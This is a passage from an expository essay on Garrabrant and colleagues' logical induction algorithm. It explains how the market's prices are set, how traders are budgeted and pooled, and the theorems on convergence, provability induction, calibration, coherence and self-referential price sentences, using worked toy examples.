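with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but the rule has a useful property. A list of prices for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the rule sends each point of the cube to another point of the cube. Because orders are continuous, so is the rule. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one point where it was.

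At such a point, the trader buys A only if its price is already 1 dollar, since otherwise the rule would raise it. Likewise, the trader sells A only if the price is already 0. The trader cannot profit in any world by paying a full dollar for a share or by giving one away.

Suppose a trader deals in only one sentence and orders 4(0.8 − p) shares at price p. The rule changes p to p + 4(0.8 − p) = 3.2 − 3p, which equals p only at 0.80, where the order is zero. If the trader instead buys one share whatever the price, the only fixed point is 1 dollar.

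Applying the rule repeatedly may not lead to the fixed point. In the example, a starting price of 0.70 becomes 1, then 0.20, and then alternates between those two values forever. MarketMaker instead tries one list of fractions after another until it finds one that works. To test a list, it calculates the value of the trade for every way of assigning true or false to the sentences in the order. The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so MarketMaker accepts a close approximation, which is why it allows the trader a gain of up to 2^−n. Over all days, these allowances add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, so the trader gains no more than 1 dollar in total.

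If no trader's order includes a sentence on a given day, its price that day is 0. A price of 0 may therefore mean only that no trader has considered the sentence yet.

### Limiting losses and pooling traders

If one trader in a pool could lose an unlimited amount, the pool could lose more than its best traders earn. Budgeter prevents this by giving each trader a budget of b dollars. On day n, for every plausible world, it compares the trader's possible loss on that day's order with its remaining funds, which are b plus the value of its past trades in that world. If the loss would exceed the funds in any of these worlds, Budgeter shrinks the whole order until the funds cover the loss in all of them.

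Suppose a trader with a budget of 1 dollar has spent 60 cents on a share of B and now wants 2 shares of A at 40 cents each. If A and B could both be false, the trader could lose 80 cents on this order but has only 40 cents left, so Budgeter halves the order to one share. From the next day on, Budgeter cancels all the trader's orders, because the trader's original strategy would by then have lost more than 1 dollar in a plausible world. Budgeter keeps cancelling them even if A or B is later proved.

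This does not hinder traders that exploit the market, which are the ones that matter. Such a trader's possible losses are limited by definition, so with a large enough budget, Budgeter never changes the trader's orders.

TradingFirm needs a list that contains every efficiently computable trader. No program can pick out exactly the programs that run in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. On day n it runs each program for as many steps as its limit allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, the trader places no order. The resulting list contains all the efficient traders and no others.

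The trader in position k joins the pool on day k. TradingFirm includes a copy of it for every whole-number budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies the orders of each copy by a fixed weight:

pooled order on day n = the sum, over all k and b, of 2^−(k+b) × (the order of trader k, limited by budget b).

Although there are infinitely many copies, only finitely many need separate treatment on any day, because a large enough budget doesn't restrict the orders. The copy of trader k with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so the pool can lose at most the sum of b × 2^−(k+b) over all k and b, which is 2 dollars.

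If some efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited profits. The pool would receive a fixed fraction of those profits, which is still unlimited, and the rest of the pool can lose at most 2 dollars, so the pool would exploit the market too. But MarketMaker sets prices in response to the pool's orders so that the pool gains at most 1 dollar in total. Therefore no efficient trader can exploit the market, and its prices satisfy the criterion.

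The same argument limits what each trader can earn. The pool gains at most 1 dollar and its other members together lose at most 2, so the copy of trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars after joining. This limit is 24,576 dollars for trader 10 with a budget of 3 dollars, and about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars for trader 100 with a budget of 1 dollar. These are upper limits, not estimates, but they show that the proof guarantees little about patterns that only a trader far down the list can detect.

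On day n, the algorithm carries out these steps:

1. The deductive process adds its new theorems, which may rule out some of the plausible worlds.
2. TradingFirm adds trader n to the pool and runs the programs of all n traders, with that day's time limits, to get their strategies.
3. Budgeter values each trader's past trades in the plausible worlds, and shrinks or cancels today's order where necessary.
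4. TradingFirm multiplies the limited orders by their fixed weights and adds them up.
5. MarketMaker searches for prices at which the pooled order gains at most 2^−n dollars.

MarketMaker searches for prices from scratch every day instead of adjusting the previous day's prices. Past prices matter only because they determine the value of past trades and because strategies may refer to them. The algorithm therefore has no explicit rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) admit that how their inductors update beliefs is "not very transparent", and leave open whether a more principled account of the individual steps is possible.

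### How a price can change before there is a proof

A toy market shows how prices change from day to day. This is a simplification, with two traders and one undecided sentence A, whereas the real algorithm has a growing pool of traders that deal in many sentences at once. At price p, one trader demands 4(0.8 − p) shares of A and the other demands 1(0.3 − p). Call them the 80-cent trader and the 30-cent trader, after the prices at which they stop trading. The market clears when their demands add up to zero:

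4(0.8 − p) + 1(0.3 − p) = 0, so p = 3.5 / 5 = 0.70.

At 70 cents, the 80-cent trader buys 0.4 of a share and the 30-cent trader sells 0.4. The price is an average of 80 and 30 cents, weighted 4 to 1 toward 80.

Suppose the 30-cent trader then does well on related sentences and its weight rises from 1 to 4. The condition becomes 4(0.8 − p) + 4(0.3 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.55. The price of A has fallen by 15 cents, although nobody has proved anything about A.

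The real algorithm never changes the weights 2^−(k+b), so success affects prices in other ways. One way is by adding to a trader's funds. If the 30-cent trader's strategy is to place larger orders when it has earned more, Budgeter will let them through, and quadrupling an order has the same effect as quadrupling the trader's weight.

Prices also change when less successful traders lose influence. Each trader has copies with budgets of 1, 2, 3, ... dollars, which carry 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... of its total weight. If the 80-cent trader has been down by between 2 and 3 dollars in some plausible world, its copies with budgets of 1 and 2 dollars have stopped trading, leaving a quarter of its weight. Its demand falls from 4(0.8 − p) to 1(0.8 − p), while the 30-cent trader still demands 1(0.3 − p), so the price is again 0.55. In general, each further dollar of possible loss halves a trader's weight.

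A trader can incur these losses without being proved wrong. Money spent on shares in a statement that is still undecided counts as lost in any plausible world where those shares are worthless. A trader that commits too much money at once can therefore lose influence even if its bets turn out to be right.

A price can change before the statement is proved for four reasons, one of which is a change in the traders' budgets. The table below shows an example of each. The last three examples start from the price of 55 cents, where both traders have weight 4.

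| Cause | What changes in the toy market | Price of A |
|---|---|---|
| Traders' budgets | The 30-cent trader's weight rises from 1 to 4 | 70 → 55 cents |
| A new trader | A trader that demands 2(0.9 − p) shares joins | 55 → 62 cents |
| More computing time | The 30-cent trader completes a calculation and now stops trading at 50 cents | 55 → 65 cents |
| A theorem about a related sentence | The deductive process releases "A or B" | 55 → 58.75 cents |

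The last row needs a price for B. Let B cost 30 cents, with a total demand of 8(0.3 − q) shares at price q. Once "A or B" is a theorem, a share of each is together worth at least a dollar, but the pair costs only 85 cents. Suppose a trader who watches for such theorems demands 4(1 − p − q) shares of each sentence. The market then clears at 58.75 cents for A and 33.75 cents for B. The pair now costs 92.5 cents, so this trader gains at least 7.5 cents per pair from the traders who sell to it. Because its funds grow and theirs shrink, it can push the prices further on later days.

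Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, a set of reading notes on the 2016 paper, attributes changes in a sentence's probability to new information from the theorem prover and the inclusion of more traders. Budgets and computing time also affect the probability. They matter most for sentences that stay undecided for a long time, because a trader's latest calculation or its record on other sentences can change those sentences' prices on days when no relevant theorem appears.

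A new trader usually has little effect at first. The trader that joins on day 30 has a total weight of 2^−30, about one billionth, and Budgeter limits what each of its copies can risk. To affect prices noticeably, the trader must first make money from mistakes that earlier traders missed.

Within the algorithm itself, only Budgeter, not MarketMaker, uses new theorems, and it uses them to decide which worlds are plausible. A trader's program can also run the deductive process for as long as its time limit allows and base its orders on the theorems it finds, as the trader in the last row does.

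As a result, a proof of A does not immediately raise the price of A to 1 dollar. The 2016 algorithm guarantees that proved sentences get probability 1 only in the limit, although Arbital states that they "obviously" do. Suppose the process proves A while the toy price is 55 cents, and neither trader changes its strategy. The 30-cent trader keeps selling one share a day and loses 45 cents on each. The price is about 63 cents once its copy with a budget of 1 dollar has stopped trading, and 70 cents once its 2-dollar copy has stopped too. As further copies stop, the price approaches 80 cents, but it rises beyond that only if another trader buys A at higher prices. TradingFirm's list always includes such a trader, because buying a proved sentence for less than a dollar is a simple and safe strategy, but the trader may take a long time to become influential.

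### Running time and speed of convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's running time as "abysmal" but do not state it in the 2016 paper. They chose their definitions to make the proofs clear rather than to save computation. The running time depends heavily on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and MarketMaker lists the fractions, and they do not specify either order.

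With ten sentences and prices in whole cents, MarketMaker searches among 101^10 possible price lists, or about 10^20, and testing each one means checking 1,024 combinations of true and false. Prices soon have to be finer than whole cents, because the permitted gain halves every day. The algorithm that sets the prices has no limit on its running time, although the traders must run in polynomial time.

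It is also impossible to say in general how long a price takes to settle. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence A and any margin ε, a day after which the price of A stays above 1 − ε if A is provable. One could then determine whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side:

- The first looks for a proof of A.
- The second looks for a margin ε and a day, later than the one calculated for that margin, on which the price of A is 1 − ε or less.

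If A is provable, only the first search succeeds. If A is not provable, only the second succeeds, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence converges to a value below 1. One of the two searches therefore always gives the answer. But no program can decide provability for a theory that can describe computations, so the supposed program cannot exist.

This applies to every logical inductor, however efficient. It rules out a single computable bound on how long prices take to settle that works for all sentences. Bounds for particular classes of sentences remain possible, but the 2016 paper gives none. Without such a bound, someone who sees a price of 0.97 on day 1,000 cannot tell from the theory whether it is close to its final value. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some trade-off between the time spent computing each day's prices and the number of days the prices need to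 settle, but leave it as an open problem.

"Logical Induction" compares its algorithm with Solomonoff induction, which no program can carry out but has inspired practical methods that combine many predictors. A practical version of logical induction might cover a narrow subject, use only very fast traders, and find approximate prices by gradient descent, a method that improves a solution in small steps. In 2016 nobody had tested whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns.

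## Learning patterns ahead of the proofs

No program can calculate, for every sentence, when its price will have settled. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every price does settle, and that a market can become confident of the later sentences in a pattern long before anyone could prove them. They argue by contradiction, supposing that a market lacks one of these properties and describing an efficient trader that would exploit it. The results therefore hold for any market that meets the criterion, not only the one their algorithm produces.

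### Every price settles

Suppose the price of a sentence A kept falling to 40 cents or less and rising again to 60 cents or more. A trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60 cents. It would gain 20 cents each time whether or not A is true, because it no longer owns the share. It doesn't need to predict the next peak, because its program just waits for the price to reach each of the two numbers. For any range that a price might keep crossing, some efficient trader is programmed with the right pair of numbers.

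The trader in the full proof differs from this sketch in two ways. Its orders vary continuously with the price, and it never holds more than one share, which keeps its risk limited. If it already holds a fraction H of a share, it orders

(1 − H) × b − H × s

shares. In this example, the buying signal b rises from 0 at 45 cents to 1 at 40 cents, and the selling signal s rises from 0 at 55 cents to 1 at 60 cents. At 42.5 cents, a trader that owns nothing buys half a share. It gains at least 10 cents on every share it buys and resells, and is never more than 45 cents down. If the price crossed the whole range infinitely often, these gains would have no limit. The price of every sentence must therefore converge, even if the sentence is independent and no proof will ever settle it.

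The prices also converge to a coherent assignment of probabilities. Gaifman showed that this requires only that theorems end at 1, that refutable sentences end at 0, and that the price of "A or B" ends at the sum of the prices of A and B whenever the theory proves that A and B are not both true. A market that broke any of these conditions would lose money to a simple trader. Suppose that A settles at 30 cents, B at 20 cents and "A or B" at 60 cents. A trader sells a share of "A or B" and buys one share each of A and B, which leaves it with 10 cents. Once the deductive process has ruled out that both are true, the three shares cancel in every plausible world, so the 10 cents are safe, and the trader can repeat the trade every day.

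Demski's program was already coherent in the limit before Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016. They see the main attraction of their method as what it does before a sentence is proved.

### Buying theorems at a discount

Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be an efficiently computable sequence of theorems. Each theorem must be quick to write down, but proving it may take any amount of time. Provability induction is the result that the price of Aₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows. For such a sequence of refutable sentences, the price approaches 0.

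To see why, suppose that Aₙ costs 95 cents or less on day n, and that this happens for infinitely many n. A trader can then proceed as follows:

1. It waits for a day n on which Aₙ costs 95 cents or less, and buys one share.
2. It buys nothing else until the deductive process has released enough theorems to make Aₙ true in every plausible world.
3. The share is now certain to be worth a dollar, so the trader has gained at least 5 cents. It returns to the first step.

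The trader has at most one unsettled share at a time, so it can never be more than 95 cents down. Every Aₙ is a theorem, so each share eventually pays a dollar, for a gain of at least 5 cents. If the price of Aₙ on day n were 95 cents or less infinitely often, the trader could keep repeating this and its profit would grow without limit. It would then exploit the market, which is impossible for a logical inductor. The price can therefore be 95 cents or less only finitely often. The same argument works for any other price below a dollar.

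An efficient trader may not detect immediately that a share has become safe, because the check can take more time than the trader has that day. In the full proof, the trader spends a limited number of steps on the check each day and treats the share as unsettled until the check succeeds. This delays the trader's profits but does not limit them.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the result with a program, prg, that takes a number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the theory cannot prove that it always does. Running the program to the end proves it for any particular n. The sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" takes almost no time to write down, however long the run, so for large enough n the market prices it close to a dollar on day n. If the run for n would finish only on day 2^n, the market would be about 10^30 days ahead at n = 100, provided it had learned the pattern by then. The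 claim that the output is 0, 1 or 2 for every n is independent of the theory, so its price settles below a dollar.

The 2016 algorithm learns a pattern by selecting among generalizations already on its list of traders, though from outside it seems to generalize from early cases. For every efficiently computable sequence of statements, the list includes a trader that buys the members of that sequence when their prices are low, whether or not they are theorems. Proofs and refutations then determine which of these traders keep their money.

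Like any induction, this can go wrong. If all the sentences in the sequence but one are theorems, the market's prices still approach a dollar, since a single exception doesn't change the limit. A market that has correctly priced the first million sentences at 99 cents may well price the false one at 99 cents too.

"Logical Induction" compares the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked the formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced, often without proof. Suppose a program takes Ramanujan's role and prints one conjecture after another, while the deductive process slowly proves them. Once enough conjectures have turned out to be theorems, Hardy starts to believe new ones that he is far from being able to prove. The comparison fits provability induction only if the program makes at most finitely many mistakes. If a tenth of its conjectures were false, with no detectable pattern to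 the mistakes, the right price would be 90 cents, and a different theorem, on statistical patterns, would apply.

### The nth sentence on the nth day

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on to a sequence in a timely manner if, for every margin ε above 0, there is a day N such that

|Pₙ(Aₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N.

Both the sentences and the probabilities have to be efficiently computable. In the market's spreadsheet, this condition concerns the diagonal. The invented prices below show what it might look like for a sequence of theorems in which the nth is proved on day n³.

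| Sentence | Proof appears on day | Price on day 10 | Price on day 100 | Price on day 1,000 | Price on day 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1,000 | **0.20** | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100th | 1,000,000 | 0 | **0.60** | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 1,000th | 1 billion | 0 | 0.35 | **0.92** | 0.98 |
| 10,000th | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | **0.98** |

The diagonal prices approach 1, although by day 10,000 only the 10th of these four sentences has a proof.

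The definition of "timely" places no limit on N, so the market could price every sentence on the diagonal at 20 cents for a billion days and still be timely. The trader that buys at 95 cents shows how slow learning might be. Suppose the proof of Aₙ appears on day n². If the trader buys the 10th sentence on day 10, it has to wait until day 100. If it buys the 101st on day 101, it waits until day 10,201, and if it buys again the next day, it waits until about day 104 million. By then it has made three purchases and may have gained only 15 cents. "Logical Induction" says that this trader was chosen to make the proof easy and that a cleverer one would profit sooner, but doesn't calculate how much sooner.

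The authors agree that checking the nth sentence on day n is arbitrary, but they argue that the choice hardly matters. If the sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … is efficiently computable, then so is A₂, A₄, A₆, …, whose nth member is sentence 2n. Provability induction applies to this faster sequence too, so the market also learns to price sentence 2n correctly by day n. The same is true of sentence n², or sentence 10n³ + 3, which on day 100 is sentence 10,000,003.

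This answers the objection that day n is a special choice, but it doesn't show when learning starts. Each of the faster sequences has its own N, which can be larger for a sequence that runs further ahead of the proofs.

A theorem called persistence of knowledge shows that, for large n, a market that is right about Aₙ on day n stays right on later days. If the final prices of the sentences approach an efficiently computable pattern p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, then the largest gap between the price of Aₙ and pₙ from day n onwards shrinks to zero as n grows. In the table, the prices to the right of the diagonal therefore become accurate as well. For theorems, the reason is the same as before, since any later fall to 95 cents would be another chance to buy a dollar at a discount.

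### Prices that anticipate later prices

Provability induction requires a sequence in which every sentence is a theorem, or every sentence is refutable. Many interesting sequences contain both kinds of sentence. One example is the sequence of claims "the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual version, Ack(3, 3) is only 61, but Ack(4, 4) has far more digits than anyone could write down. Each claim is easy to state, and a long enough computation would settle it in principle. The final prices are therefore all 0 or 1, but no efficient program seems able to compute which.

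Preemptive learning covers such sequences. For each n, watch the price of Aₙ from day n onwards and note the highest price it ever reaches. The theorem is that

lim inf Pₙ(Aₙ) = lim inf (highest price of Aₙ from day n onwards),

where the lim inf of a sequence is the lowest level to which it keeps returning, however far along one looks. Suppose that every sentence far enough along the sequence will cost at least 70 cents at some time from day n onwards. If the market kept offering such sentences for 65 cents on day n, a trader could buy them and resell them at 70 cents. It would never have to find out whether any of them is true. The prices on day n must therefore rise to about 70 cents too.

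A matching result holds for the lowest prices. If every sentence will at some point cost 30 cents or less, a trader can sell on day n and buy back later, so the market cannot keep charging much more than 30 cents on day n.

If the price of each digit claim stays at 10 cents for a long time before going to $0 or $1, then each claim costs at least 10 cents at some time and at most 10 cents at some time. Both results therefore apply, and the price on day n must approach 10 cents, whether it starts above or below. In general, if the market would eventually price each sentence according to a pattern, it learns to do so by day n.

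Preemptive learning only compares earlier prices with later ones. A market could price every claim that a digit has a particular value at 40 cents until the day the digit was known, without violating the theorem. A separate argument is needed to explain why the price should be 10 cents.

### Ten per cent on a remote digit

The explanation needs a definition of what it means for a fixed sequence of true and false sentences to look random. Garrabrant and colleagues define this relative to a market. A weighting gives each sentence Aᵢ a number wᵢ between 0 and 1, and these numbers must add up to infinity. If they are all 0 or 1, the weighting simply picks out an infinite part of the sequence. An efficient program must produce the weighting, and the weights may vary continuously with the market's prices so far. Let tᵢ be 1 if Aᵢ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The sequence is pseudorandom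 with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) approaches p as n grows.

The theorem is that the price of Aₙ on day n approaches p if no efficient selection method, even one that looks at the market's prices, picks out sentences that are true more or less often than the rest.

Suppose the digit claims are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, but their price on day n is 5 cents or less for infinitely many n. A trader buys on those days, limiting its unsettled purchases to one share in total. A thousand shares cost at most 50 dollars and should bring in about 100. The claims cannot be cheap only on days when they are false, because the trader's own purchases form one of the weightings permitted in the definition of pseudorandomness, so a tenth of them must pay off in the long run. A sequence of theorems is the special case with frequency 1, and the paper's full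 proof of provability induction consists of little more than this observation.

The result for pi assumes that no efficient method can predict the digits of pi at Ackermann positions, which nobody has proved. If someone found a quick way to do slightly better than chance, a trader could use it, and 10 cents would no longer be the right price.

The appropriate price also depends on which digit of pi is in question. The abstract of the 2016 paper refers to the nth digit, but a program can compute that digit in time polynomial in n. The sentences "the nth digit of pi is d", with the correct digit filled in for d, are therefore an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, and for large n a logical inductor prices them close to a dollar by day n. A price of 10 cents is appropriate only if the digit is too hard to compute by the day in question, as in the Ackermann example.

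Yuan gives an informal version of the argument for his example, the 10^100th digit. If the market did not give a probability of about 1/10 to claims that such a digit has a particular value, a bookmaker could keep betting on later and later digits and make money each time. The argument depends on the whole series of bets. The 10^100th digit is the 100th in the sequence of digits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the theorem does not determine the price of a claim about it on day 100.

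### When a good forecaster has a bad record

Provability induction and related results show that a market learns patterns that exist. Calibration concerns whether the patterns in its prices are real. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are true. Suppose the theory can prove or refute every sentence in a sequence, and we select the nth sentence whenever a logical inductor's price for it on day n is close to 80 cents. If this selects infinitely many sentences and the share of true ones converges, it converges to about 80 per cent.

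A forecaster can easily fake calibration. Suppose it gives 80 per cent to 100 claims, of which only 70 are true. If it also gives 80 per cent to 50 claims that it knows to be true, then 120 of the 150 claims are true, which is exactly 80 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, unbiasedness. For every weighting of the kind used to define pseudorandomness, the average difference between price and truth converges to 0, if it converges at all. If the market always overpriced the even-numbered sentences and underpriced the others, a weighting that selects the even-numbered ones would reveal the bias.

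The condition that the average converges can fail even when a reasoner chooses the best available probabilities. In an example called "clusters", the first sentence states that the digit of pi at position Ack(1, 1) is even. The next 10 sentences all state this about position Ack(2, 2), the next 100 about Ack(3, 3), and so on. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence in the later clusters 50 per cent. But if the fourth cluster is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, or 90 per cent. If the fifth is then false, at most 1,111 of the first 11,111 are true, or 10 per cent. The share of true sentences keeps swinging between these extremes forever. For such a sequence, the theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps coming back close to 0.

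The same difficulty arose with the coins whose results arrived later and later, and the remedy is similar. If a weighting selects sentences so far apart that an efficient program can work out each answer before the market has to price the next, the average error on them goes to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues also extend the theorem on pseudorandom sequences by testing the frequency of truth only with weightings that spread their weight thinly over time. The clusters meet this looser definition if the digits are unpredictable, so the market's probabilities for them approach 50 per cent. Judging the market by its record would then be misleading, because the record is terrible even though the probabilities are right.

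### Three answers that share a dollar

The market learns that prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2, but this does not determine how it should divide its confidence among the three answers. Each of the sequences "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" may include statements that are not theorems. The sequences need not be pseudorandom either, because a second program might help predict the output of the first.

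The market does learn that the three prices should add up to a dollar. Suppose that on day n the three sentences cost 50, 40 and 25 cents, 115 cents in all. A trader sells one share of each and waits for the run to finish. Exactly one share then pays a dollar, so the trader keeps 15 cents. If the three cost only 85 cents together, the trader buys one of each and also gains 15 cents. If the total differed from a dollar by at least some fixed amount infinitely often on the diagonal, the market would lose money without limit. The total must therefore approach a dollar, long before anyone can settle which answer is right.

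The requirement that the three prices total about a dollar doesn't favor any of the answers. Prices of 33, 33 and 34 cents satisfy it, and so do prices of 98, 1 and 1, even if the true answer is priced at 1 cent. Other relations have to narrow the choice. If prg outputs 0 whenever a helper program reports an error, the market learns to price "prg(n) = 0" at least as high as "the helper reports an error on n". If 2 is a more likely answer when the helper outputs 17, evidence that it outputs 17 can raise the price of "prg(n) = 2", while the other two prices fall to keep the total near a dollar.

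The general result is affine coherence. It covers any relation of the form

c₁X₁ + … + cₖXₖ ≥ b,

where each X is 1 if a given sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose an efficient program can write down such a relation for every n, and that each relation holds in every world consistent with the theory. Then the market's prices on day n satisfy the nth relation with an error that shrinks to zero. For example, if exactly three out of every seven sentences are true and nobody can tell which, the seven prices approach a total of 3. The numbers c and b may change from day to day and even depend on the market's prices.

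The theorem covers only relations in which the absolute values of the coefficients and any constant term add up to less than some fixed bound. Any fixed number of competing answers, whether three or three thousand, meets this condition. But if there are n competing answers on day n, the theorem doesn't guarantee that their prices add up to about a dollar, because n small errors can add up to a large one.

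Affine coherence settles the question that *Inductive Coherence* left open in April 2016. For the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n), exactly one of the ten possible answers is correct, so their prices approach a total of $1. If the digits are pseudorandom, each price also approaches 10 cents. One market has both properties because traders that look for logical relations and traders that look for frequencies bet against the same prices.

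Mathematicians are also guided by looser relations than this. In a discussion below Yuan's article, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with four others, argued that a logical inductor also detects analogies. Suppose an efficient program can list two sequences of hard sentences about different kinds of object, and the nth sentences are usually both true or both false. Their prices then become similar over time, except where the market has better information about one of them. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies can be written as two such lists, matched one for one, and Benson-Tilsen agreed.

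### One conjecture on one day

Shulman's doubt applies to more than analogies. The theorems about timely learning concern infinite sequences of sentences that an efficient program can write down, whereas a mathematician often wants to know how much to believe a single conjecture today. If the sequence repeats that one conjecture forever, the theorems imply only that its price converges, and that it converges to the right value if there is a proof.

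In the same discussion, the philosopher David Corfield quoted the topologist John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces. According to Morgan, experts had not agreed on whether it was true until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that implied it. Thurston's evidence had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture, yet experts came to believe both. This seems to be excellent reasoning ahead of a proof. Because of the implication, a logical inductor must eventually price the Poincaré conjecture at least as high as the broader one. But mathematicians have since proved both, so in any theory that contains those proofs both prices end at a dollar anyway. The theorems would allow the price of the Poincaré conjecture to stay at 5 cents throughout the decades in which the experts were changing their minds.

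Garrabrant and colleagues reply that each single sentence belongs to many sequences. The claim "prg(32) = 17" is the 32nd in the sequence "prg(n) = 17" and the 17th in the sequence "prg(32) = n", and it is related to other sequences such as "prg(n) > n". If the market has learned the patterns in these sequences, the price of the claim should reflect them all. I think this is a good reason to expect sensible prices eventually, but it doesn't show that the market has learned any of the patterns by day 32, because each sequence again has its own N.

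In reply to Shulman, Benson-Tilsen suggested that if mathematicians reach accurate guesses by some mental procedure, an efficient program could presumably use the same procedure to trade. The market would then have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians, even if nobody could describe the procedure as a pattern in two lists.

This might take a very long time, because the 2016 algorithm adds the trader in position k to its pool only on day k. If TradingFirm lists programs from shortest to longest, a typical 1,000-bit program is at around position 2^1000, so it joins on about day 10^301. A program that captured a mathematician's judgment would surely need far more than 1,000 bits. A different order could move a few chosen programs forward, but only by moving others back.

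The criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day, as in the example of the market that sold "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets' prices differ on only finitely many days, then either both markets are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, someone sets all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23, and it is still a logical inductor. So no finite record of prices can show whether a market is a logical inductor.

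Garrabrant and colleagues answer that a logical inductor always recovers from such errors, but the recovery has no deadline. They concede that people could disagree about how well it meets a standard that it reaches only in the limit, and they call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To know the prices on day 1,000, one would have to examine a particular algorithm with its traders listed in a particular order.

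## Beliefs about its own present and future prices

A computable market is a program, so a theory that can describe computations can describe the market. "On day 1,000, the price of Goldbach's conjecture is above 70 cents" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic. Written in full, it contains the pricing program's code and states that the program's output for that day and that conjecture is above 0.7. Because the computation is finite, the deductive process will eventually prove or refute the sentence. On day 1,000, however, the market has to price the sentence while it is still setting the price of Goldbach's conjecture.

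### Introspection

The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that someone who knows something should also know that she knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for prices, though they are not sure that Hintikka's requirement is reasonable. People may know things without being aware of it, and it is unclear where the chain of knowing that one knows should stop.

For a single sentence on a single day, the market may not yet have learned how a claim about a price relates to the price itself. The theorem therefore concerns an efficiently computable sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … and a price range from aₙ to bₙ for each day. Let Qₙ be the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(Aₙ) < bₙ", and choose any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that for every n:

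- If Pₙ(Aₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ(Qₙ) > 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(Aₙ) is outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ(Qₙ) < εₙ.

Suppose the range is 60 to 70 cents, the margin is 1 cent, and n is large. If Aₙ costs 65 cents, the market assigns a probability near 1 to the statement that the price is in the range. If Aₙ costs 75 cents, that probability is near 0. If Aₙ costs 69.5 cents, the theorem doesn't apply.

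The proof relies on traders being able to use today's prices in their strategies. A trader can buy Qₙ whenever the price of Aₙ is well inside the range. Qₙ is then true, so the share will be worth a dollar once the deductive process has reproduced the market's calculation. If Qₙ cost 90 cents or less on infinitely many such days, the trader could gain at least 10 cents each time without knowing whether Aₙ is true. The trader needs this margin inside the range because orders must vary continuously with prices. It buys a whole share of Qₙ when Aₙ costs 69 cents, half a share at 69.5 cents and nothing at 70 cents.

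### A sentence that is true if it costs less than 50 cents

Gödel's methods also yield sentences about their own prices. For each n, there is a sentence Lₙ for which the theory proves

Lₙ if and only if Pₙ(Lₙ) < 0.5.

Let Lₙ be the sentence "Lₙ costs less than 50 cents on day n", a relative of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". If Lₙ costs less than 50 cents that day, it is true, so a share is worth a dollar and the price is too low. If it costs 50 cents or more, it is false, so a share is worth nothing and the price is too high. Either way, someone who knew the exact price could make money.

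Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Lₙ on day n approaches 50 cents. If it were 45 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader who bought on those days would always buy true sentences and gain at least 55 cents on each. If it were 55 cents or more on infinitely many days, a trader could sell false sentences at that price. The same argument works for smaller margins, including margins that shrink every day, because a trader can respond more steeply to the price over time. For large n, the price must therefore be within 2^−n dollars of 50 cents. If the sentences mention another threshold p between 0 and 1, their prices approach p.

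The theory avoids a contradiction here because orders are continuous, so the market can always find a price, and because the introspection theorem has a margin. The price of Lₙ is so close to 50 cents that it falls within that margin, where the theorem doesn't apply. If the market could always tell whether Lₙ cost less than 50 cents, it would be nearly certain whether Lₙ was true, and the price would be close to $1 or $0. Instead, the market can be confident that the price is very near 50 cents without being confident which side it is on.

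The price can't be exactly 50 cents every day, because all the sentences would then be false and a trader could gain 50 cents a day by selling one share daily. It also can't always be slightly below 50 cents, because all the sentences would then be true. The theorem on unbiasedness implies that the proportion of true sentences among the first n keeps returning to near one half. With a threshold of 80 cents, the proportion keeps returning to near 80 per cent.

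Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability below 80 per cent to this claim at 10 a.m. tomorrow". If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability will be above 80 per cent, which makes the claim false. Becoming confident that it is false makes it true, because your probability will then be below 80 per cent. The stable response is a probability so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it to be below that figure.

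### The expected value of an uncomputed number

Beliefs about later prices require expected values, since a later price could be any number between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues define an uncertain quantity as a formula that, according to the theory, describes exactly one number. Examples include the output of a long computation and the number that equals 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise.

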